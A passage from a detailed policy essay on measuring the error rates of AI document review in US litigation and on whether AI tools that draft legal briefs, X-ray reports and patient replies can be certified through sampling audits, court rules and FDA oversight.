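The older tool scores higher on both lines, but the second line makes it look better than it is. The reviewers read 34,409 documents the tool put forward, more than three quarters of the collection. If all of those count as selected, a recall of 97.2% is not very impressive. aiR selected less than a quarter of the collection, judging by the precision figures. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that using the older tool without reviewers to filter its choices would probably be disproportionate.

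Cormack and Grossman's better evidence comes from S-CAL, a machine-learning method they published in 2016. They trained it on the junior reviewers' coding of just 2,000 documents, and it roughly matched aiR at both of aiR's practical settings. Converting the documents into a form the program could use took less than an hour, and training and running it took eight seconds. Coding 2,000 documents at the reviewers' pace would take perhaps 50 to 65 hours, which is more than the 18 hours the lawyer spent on aiR but far less than 1,123 hours. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in their method's success, as Relativity has in aiR's, but anyone can check their method, while Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential.

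The second table also shows where the older process went wrong. The software put forward about 71 of the expert's 73 documents, and the junior reviewers then rejected 24 of those. Some of these rejections were probably mistakes and others reasonable differences of opinion. Either way, the reviewers accounted for most of the gap between the two processes.

The team's quality check missed this because it sampled only the documents that the review had set aside. It put the share of responsive material found at 100%. Cameron calls this "validation theatre". The *Broiler Chicken* protocol would have had a good chance of catching the problem, because it also samples documents that a person has read and rejected.

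The researchers also showed the expert aiR's reasoning on 151 close calls he had marked nonresponsive. He changed ten to responsive and six to "borderline". If he was right the second time, his first reading had found only 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%, about the same recall as aiR. But Cameron points out that nobody knows whether aiR corrected him or merely persuaded him. The researchers did not test whether seeing its reasoning could also lead him to abandon a correct answer. This is another reason for experts to code a validation sample blind.

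The study covers one case, one team of reviewers and one set of prompts. The opioid litigation was also heavily publicized, so a model may have been trained on more text about it than about an obscure contract dispute. The study shows that aiR did a difficult job about as well as good older software, and with far less human labor than the staffed review, but it does not show that aiR was more accurate than the best alternative.

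### Whether it is still TAR

Beeler's first reason for refusing the error figures depended on calling aiR a form of TAR. Many lawyers agree with her. Holland & Knight (2026) write that "Gen AI is TAR", and Ahmadia and colleagues call it TAR "with a new classification engine". Three of those five work for Relativity, which sells aiR. Minerva26 objects that traditional TAR learns from documents that lawyers have coded, while aiR used none and made the final decisions itself. The *Cerebras* parties set separate rules for TAR and AI review.

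The objection about final decisions is the weaker of the two, because older TAR also discards documents that nobody reads. In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal took a more cautious view of generative AI in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal said in *Gormsen v. Meta* that AI-assisted review is neither experimental nor generally inappropriate where it supplements human review under rigorous checks. The tribunal approved it as an aid, while LinkedIn used aiR to replace most first readings.

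Whether language-model review is called TAR makes no difference to counting missed documents. A random sample of the discard set works the same way whether a keyword, a classifier or a language model rejected the documents. The name matters more when a protocol written for TAR governs what a party must disclose, because such a protocol may cover seed sets but not prompts or model versions.

It may also matter for proportionality. Older TAR gives each document a score, so a judge can ask what another five points of recall would cost, as the Dynamo figures showed. According to Cormack and Grossman, aiR offered only two workable settings in the Redgrave study, one liberal and one strict, and no principled way to choose between them.

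### Who should see the prompts and the error rates

Toal and colleagues defend Beeler's approach, arguing that the party holding the documents is usually best placed to decide how to search them. They see no reason to hold AI to a higher standard than keywords or older TAR. Peck had argued the same in *Hyles* and *Rio Tinto*. Both arguments have the same weakness, because equal treatment gives the requesting party no assurance if nobody has to disclose a measurement.

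Two days after Beeler signed her order, another judge in the same district was less protective. In *FTC v. Uber*, a different case from the 2024 Uber litigation, the company had used older TAR software. The court ordered it to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked nonresponsive. According to the review company DISCO, the parties had not agreed on transparency terms, and the government had challenged the share of documents that the tool found responsive. The two rulings are compatible if a requesting party may examine the review process only when it raises a specific challenge. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep reaching different conclusions where no protocol settles the matter.

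Minerva26 advises requesting parties to negotiate for disclosure at the start of a case. The advice is sound, but a party that holds most of the documents has little reason to agree unless it expects to save money by avoiding later disputes. And the LinkedIn plaintiffs could hardly have written detailed terms in 2023 for a product their opponent would announce in 2026.

American law generally protects *work product*, the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, because it can reveal their thinking. Berman and colleagues note that this protection usually covers the instructions lawyers write for human reviewers, but say it is not yet clear whether courts will treat AI prompts the same way.

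In November 2026, a federal judge in Connecticut ordered the disclosure of prompts used by an expert witness's team. The Conservation Law Foundation is suing over pollution from a fuel terminal, and its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, had used GPT-4o to choose which documents to review. Twigger (2026), in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, reports that Judge Vernon Oliver considered the prompts part of "the basis" for her opinions, which an expert must disclose. The foundation had said that nobody stored the experimental prompts, so it may be unable to supply a full set.

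The ruling does not settle what a producing party must disclose, because a company answering a document request is not offering expert testimony. Peck had drawn the same distinction in *Da Silva Moore* when he declined to apply the test for expert evidence. A Kansas ruling in December, *Airbnb v. Tillman*, concerned confidentiality rather than accuracy. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that a defendant broke a confidentiality order by giving an AI agent access to Airbnb's files without first certifying the required safeguards.

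A court could keep a lawyer's prompts private and still order disclosure of the elusion rate (the estimated share of discarded documents that are relevant), along with the sizes of the sample and the discard set. These figures reveal almost nothing about strategy. A prompt may reveal which facts the lawyer thinks are dangerous, and even a perfect prompt would not show how many relevant documents the model missed.

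## Which lessons carry over to AI that writes

The disputes in *Schulte* and *Cerebras* were about language models that label documents people have already written. Similar models can also draft a court brief, a report on an X-ray, or a reply to a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together. Lawyers have quickly started using them to write. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

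Anyone who wants courts and regulators to accept such drafts can appeal to the history of address readers, TAR and mammogram software. The argument from precedent runs:

1. Authorities accepted imperfect tools once someone had measured how often they were wrong.
2. People can measure how often generative AI is wrong.
3. Therefore authorities can certify generative AI too.

The first premise oversimplifies the history. The Postal Service tested its address readers, but Judge Peck approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore* without setting a limit on errors, and the FDA approved ImageChecker without a count of how many more cancers radiologists found by using it. Still, there is more reason to accept a tool when its error rate is known, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

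That premise is true in a narrow sense. Williams cites one study in which general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58% to 82% of questions about case law, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Both studies tested products from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. They also measured only how often the tools failed. According to Williams, a lawyer deciding how far to rely on a draft also needs to know how severe the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. He found no study of legal AI that measured either.

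### Why document review was easy to measure

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, regards TAR as the one area of legal AI with a good body of evidence. He credits three properties of the task:

- The software classifies a fixed set of documents.
- People can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost.
- The legal standard is itself a rate, so a measured rate is a suitable answer.

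He argues that drafted text lacks all three. A brief is a single piece of writing rather than one item in a closed collection. Checking it can take as much work as writing it. And a court does not treat one invented case in a brief the way it treats a 5% miss rate in document review.

Testers can evaluate a month's output of AI-written briefs or X-ray reports if they have a random sample and a way to score each document. They tested address readers and mammogram programs this way, even though each envelope or patient was different from the last. The lack of a fixed set is therefore less serious than Williams suggests. He writes that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because they depend on repeated trials with stable right answers.

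Testing gives less certainty about AI drafting than about document review. When lawyers sample a discard set, the result describes the documents they are about to withhold. A test of last month's drafts can only predict the quality of next month's, and that prediction fails if users start giving the tool harder work.

The time it takes to check the work is a bigger obstacle. A lawyer can usually decide within a minute or two whether an email is responsive. To learn whether a brief has left out an important case, someone has to research the question again. If that takes ten hours, a sample of 200 briefs takes 2,000 hours, far too many for a single firm. A developer with thousands of customers could take on that work, which is a good reason to certify such products centrally rather than have each user validate them. Even then, two good lawyers may disagree about what the brief should have contained,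 probably more often than they disagree about whether an email is responsive.

Williams overstates how far the law had settled on an acceptable rate for TAR. The discovery rules contain no such rate, and even the recall range in the *Broiler Chicken* order was not a pass-fail threshold. But he is right to contrast document review with brief writing. Judges accept a rate for a document production because nobody expects the production to be complete, but no judge would be satisfied to hear that 99.6% of the cases cited in a firm's briefs are real.

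### Errors in the text and omissions

Williams divides the mistakes in a draft into two kinds. An error of *commission* is something wrong in the text. An error of *omission* is something that should be there but is not. Both occur in all three kinds of writing:

| | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | A case that does not exist | A controlling decision that goes the other way |
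| X-ray report | A fracture in the wrong arm | A small nodule in the lung |
| Answer to a patient | The wrong dose | No advice to go to the emergency room |

A reader can find an error of commission by checking what the draft states, though some are much easier to find than others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested AI systems on legal briefs with false citations added. Williams reports that the systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names. They were unreliable at finding wrong page references and real cases that the brief misrepresented, which are also the errors a busy judge is most likely to miss.

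A draft that omits something doesn't show what is missing. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch an omission "even in principle", and that the only way to find it is to redo the work. He cites a New York judge who often sees AI-assisted filings that omit controlling decisions by the state's own appeal courts.

A reader who has only the draft cannot tell what it omits, just as a requesting party who has only the production cannot tell what the review missed. But people can redo a sample of the work and count the omissions. With a common type of drafting tool, which uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, they can also test the search step separately. The program first fetches passages from a library, such as a database of court decisions, and the model then writes its answer from them. If the program never fetches the decisive case, the model cannot use it as a source.

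Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat the passages that the program did not fetch as a discard set. An auditor draws a random sample of them and checks whether any contain evidence needed for a correct answer. In a library of millions of passages, hardly any will bear on a given question, so a random sample will usually miss them. They suggest that starting from passages known to be relevant may be more useful. A tester could take 300 legal questions whose controlling cases are well established and count how often the program fetches them.

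This tests only whether the system retrieves the right case. A model can be given the right case and still produce text that ignores or contradicts it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say their guarantees do not address this separate failure.

### What an error rate says about the next brief

Fabricated citations have received the most attention, and they are easy to count. Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 randomly chosen citations from the drafts its AI tool produced last month and finds that four are fabricated. The estimated rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.0%. At that estimated rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one fabricated citation, if the errors are scattered at random. If they cluster in a few drafts, fewer briefs will be affected, but each of those will contain more fabricated citations on average.

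A stream of drafts does yield an error rate, but that rate does not show whether the brief a partner is about to sign contains an invented case. If the brief does contain one, the partner cannot defend it by citing an error rate of 0.4%.

In the German mammogram study, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 exams that the software had tagged as normal. That figure would reassure a woman whose exam was tagged normal, but it would not show that she is free of cancer. If we rejected every method whose error rate leaves the individual case uncertain, we would have to reject screening software and radiologists too.

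The difference is whether people have another way to check. A woman who wants to be certain today has no cheap test that would settle the question, so a low error rate is the best anyone can offer her. But someone can look up a case in a database in a few minutes and check all 20 citations in about an hour, so a court has no reason to tolerate even a very low rate of invented cases. Sampling is most useful for errors that take too much work to look for in every draft, such as a misstated holding or a missing authority.

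In tests by Liu and colleagues, no checking software combined high recall with high precision. The system with the highest recall found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. If real briefs contain fewer errors than the test briefs, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flags. Newer models did not always fabricate less than older ones, so a firm cannot assume that an upgrade will solve the problem.

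### New York relies on the signature

New York's courts have decided not to ask lawyers who use AI to prepare court papers for an error rate. Under Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026, courts should neither prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers nor require them to disclose it (New York State Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). The rule does not cover evidence.

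An appendix contains a model rule that each court may adopt. Under this rule, anyone who uses AI on a paper must understand what the tool can and cannot do, review the paper carefully, and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they did the review and that the paper contains no fabrications, and the court may punish them if that certification is false. A notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) describes the duty to review as if it applied everywhere, but the order includes it only in the optional rule. Lawyers throughout the state were already responsible for false statements in the papers they sign.

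The courts' advisory committee had recommended this approach. It preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper" to a ban or a disclosure requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026). By contrast, a bill described in the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* would make lawyers file an affidavit disclosing that they had used generative AI. Judges could use these disclosures to decide which papers to check more closely, but not to determine whether anything in them was wrong. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no special orders on AI, though lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions.

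Under New York's model rule, a lawyer who signs a paper certifies that it contains no fabrications. This is stricter than federal discovery, where the lawyer certifies only that they made a reasonable inquiry. Requiring an error rate of zero is sensible here because a lawyer can meet it by looking up every citation.

But it covers only errors of commission. The court system's notice bases the new rule partly on Rule 3.3 of the state's rules of professional conduct, which does deal with one kind of omission. If a controlling decision goes directly against the client and the other side has not mentioned it, the lawyer must tell the court about it. But this applies only to decisions the lawyer *knows* about, so it doesn't help when the AI leaves one out and the lawyer never learns of it.

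Williams studied New York's rules, reports and training materials on AI and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates and independent tests. In place of that evidence, they prescribe training, checklists and human review. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material.

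The same complaint applied to TAR, but the better TAR protocols included a sample. The sample gave the other side a number to inspect, whereas a lawyer's careful reading of a draft does not.

One database Williams cites lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others prepared with AI over the same period, so we can't tell how often this happens or whether signatures are making it rarer. The duty is hardest on people without a lawyer, who must make the same certification where a court has adopted the model rule. A lawyer can check a citation in a professional database and may notice that an argument has left something out, but a tenant fighting an eviction may be able to do neither. The court system is more cautious about its own work, and its interim policy describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research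 by judges and court staff.

### The federal evidence rule that stalled

Federal rulemakers came closer to asking for measurements, but for evidence at trial rather than lawyers' briefs. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains the gap they wanted to close. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, the judge can test the tool's reliability under Rule 702, the rule for expert evidence. Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a party offers the output without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a facial recognition program with no idea how it works. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

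In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the tests for expert evidence to "machine-generated" output. Most commenters thought that term too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers only AI and requires notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof. The accompanying note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low rate of error. It also suggests questions for the judge, including:

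- Has anyone validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Does the other side have enough information about how it works?

This is the argument from precedent in legal form. Under the note, a party that cannot explain how a model reached its answer may still get the answer admitted if an expert shows how the developer trained the model and validation studies establish a low error rate. The note does not specify how low, but it addresses one weakness of certification, because a study of the tool on a different kind of case would not satisfy the first question.

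None of this is in force. The committee took no action on the redraft in May and decided to consult experts in the fall. Any version was then at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium that was to consider whether the rule was necessary. The committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, a separate problem, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

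Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover an AI-drafted brief. A brief is argument, and the judge can check its citations without hearing from an expert.

### The FDA and generative devices

The FDA can already demand evidence before a company sells a medical product, but not every program that writes medical text is a medical device. A program that drafts findings from an X-ray falls under the FDA's rules because it analyzes a medical image, while one that only tidies up a radiologist's dictation generally does not.

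The agency has consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee twice about generative AI. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the committee discussed generative devices in general: what evidence their makers should supply before sale, how makers should manage risks, and how to monitor the products afterward. Such devices are hard to test because the same question can produce different answers, and because the maker often builds on a model that another company controls and can change.

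An FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2025 covered mental health devices, including chatbots that might treat depression. The FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device for that purpose. An open conversation with a patient is very different from labeling a fixed set of documents, because nobody can list in advance what the patient will say or what a good answer must include.

The committee only advises, and the FDA was still asking for comments in August 2026. The chest X-ray program the FDA cleared in September is a limited precedent, because a foundation model can classify images or write about them, and clearance for one use does not settle how to test the other.

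### A certificate for a tool that drafts X-ray reports

An invented example shows what certification of a drafting tool might involve. The tool drafts reports on chest X-rays, and a radiologist looks at each image, corrects the draft and signs it. The scheme has five parts:

1. **Narrow task.** The certificate covers only chest X-rays of adult outpatients, taken on listed machines.
2. **Graded errors.** A *grave* error could change the patient's treatment that day, such as failing to mention a collapsed lung. A *moderate* one could change later care, such as inventing a nodule that leads to a needless scan. A *minor* one affects only the wording. Testers count errors of commission and omission separately.
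3. **Sampling audit.** Radiologists independent of the maker read 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays without seeing the drafts, write their own reports, and then compare. The tool fails if more than one draft contains a grave error. It must also mention the urgent finding in at least 279 of another 300 X-rays, in all of which later tests confirmed one.
4. **Cases left to people.** The tool writes five drafts of each report. If they disagree about anything urgent, or if the image is poor, the radiologist gets no draft and starts from scratch.
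5. **Retesting.** The certificate names the version of the model, the prompt and the settings. If any of them changes, the tool needs a new test on new X-rays.

The narrow task makes measurement possible because it limits what a report has to contain. Testers could go further and score the drafts against a list of 30 possible findings. But that would make the task very close to classification, and the certificate would give little assurance about the sentences around those findings, where a draft might wrongly describe a nodule as unchanged since last year. Hospitals would also be tempted to use a good tool on children or emergency patients, which the note to the draft evidence rule calls "function creep". Software could block such use only if the patient's record is correct.

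The grades depend on judgment. A fracture reported in the wrong arm may be harmless for one patient and disastrous for another who is about to have surgery. Radiologists will disagree about some grades, and the scheme doesn't specify how many moderate errors are as bad as one grave error. Setting the limits also means choosing how much harm to accept. The testers should therefore grade reports written entirely by radiologists in the same way, without knowing which reports are which. A limit of 0.5% for the tool looks reasonable if radiologists working alone also make grave errors in 0.5% of reports, but not if they make them in 0.1%.

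**The audit** is expensive and fairly crude. Finding no more than one grave error in 1,000 drafts shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 0.5%. At five minutes for each X-ray, the work takes about 83 hours. The chance of passing depends on how good the tool really is:

| True rate of grave errors | Chance of passing |
|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 4% |

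A tool with a true rate of 0.2%, well within the limit, would fail more often than it passed. A larger sample would be fairer to the maker but would cost more.

The test on the 1,000 X-rays is also a weak check for omissions. If 1% of outpatients have an urgent finding, only about ten of the images will contain one. A tool that misses a fifth of urgent findings would make grave errors in only 0.2% of its reports, and it would pass the test about four times in ten. The 3% elusion limit in *Cerebras* has the same weakness.

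The extra 300 X-rays are meant to prevent it. Finding 279 of them shows with 95% confidence that the tool's recall for urgent findings is above 90%. But the set includes only cases in which somebody eventually found the problem, so it will contain very few abnormalities of a kind that radiologists and later tests both tend to miss. The tool may well miss those too.

**Leaving cases to people** works only if the tool can identify the difficult ones. Chow's rule depends on a trustworthy estimate of the chance of error, but one of the studies Williams cites found that language models' stated confidence in their legal answers did not track their accuracy. Comparing five drafts avoids relying on stated confidence, but all five come from the same model and can contain the same mistake. The maker could also improve its score by withholding drafts for every hard case, so the certificate should include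 the share of X-rays the tool left to people, just as the Postal Service looked at the read rate along with the error rate.

The radiologist who signs the report is supposed to catch the remaining errors, but the scheme so far has not tested whether that happens. Testers could put known errors into some drafts, in an exercise that affects no patients, and count how many the radiologists correct. If the tool makes grave errors in 0.4% of drafts and radiologists catch three quarters of them, 0.1% of reports will reach patients with a grave error. If years of good drafts make the radiologists less careful and they catch only half, that rises to 0.2%. A short exercise can't measure that decline, and neither could the reader studies of mammogram software.

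**Retesting** works only if somebody knows when the model has changed, and Williams says a model's performance is often not stable even within a named version. The maker would need a frozen copy, which the company that supplies the underlying model may refuse to provide or may stop supporting. Each new test also needs new X-rays with confirmed findings, which are slow to collect. Williams writes that some legal tools get a new model "every few months". If developers release a new model every three months, the results of a test that takes two months to organize will soon be out of date.

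Hospitals could fill the gap by rereading 100 reports a week. Suppose an unnoticed change raises the rate of grave errors from 0.1% to 0.5%. Over ten weeks, the hospital would expect to find about five grave errors instead of one, which is probably enough to raise suspicion. If the tool drafts 2,000 reports a week, radiologists will have received about 100 drafts with grave errors by then.

Among other kinds of writing, a tenant's answer to an eviction claim is a fairly good candidate for the scheme, because a housing lawyer can list the available defenses and check whether a draft has left one out. An appeal brief on a new question of law is a poor candidate, because no later test will confirm what it should have contained. Replies to patients might qualify if the tool handles only prescription renewals and a nurse reads each reply before it goes out. If the replies go straight to the patient,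 the tool has replaced the nurse, and a patient who does not know what a reply should have included cannot check it in the nurse's place.
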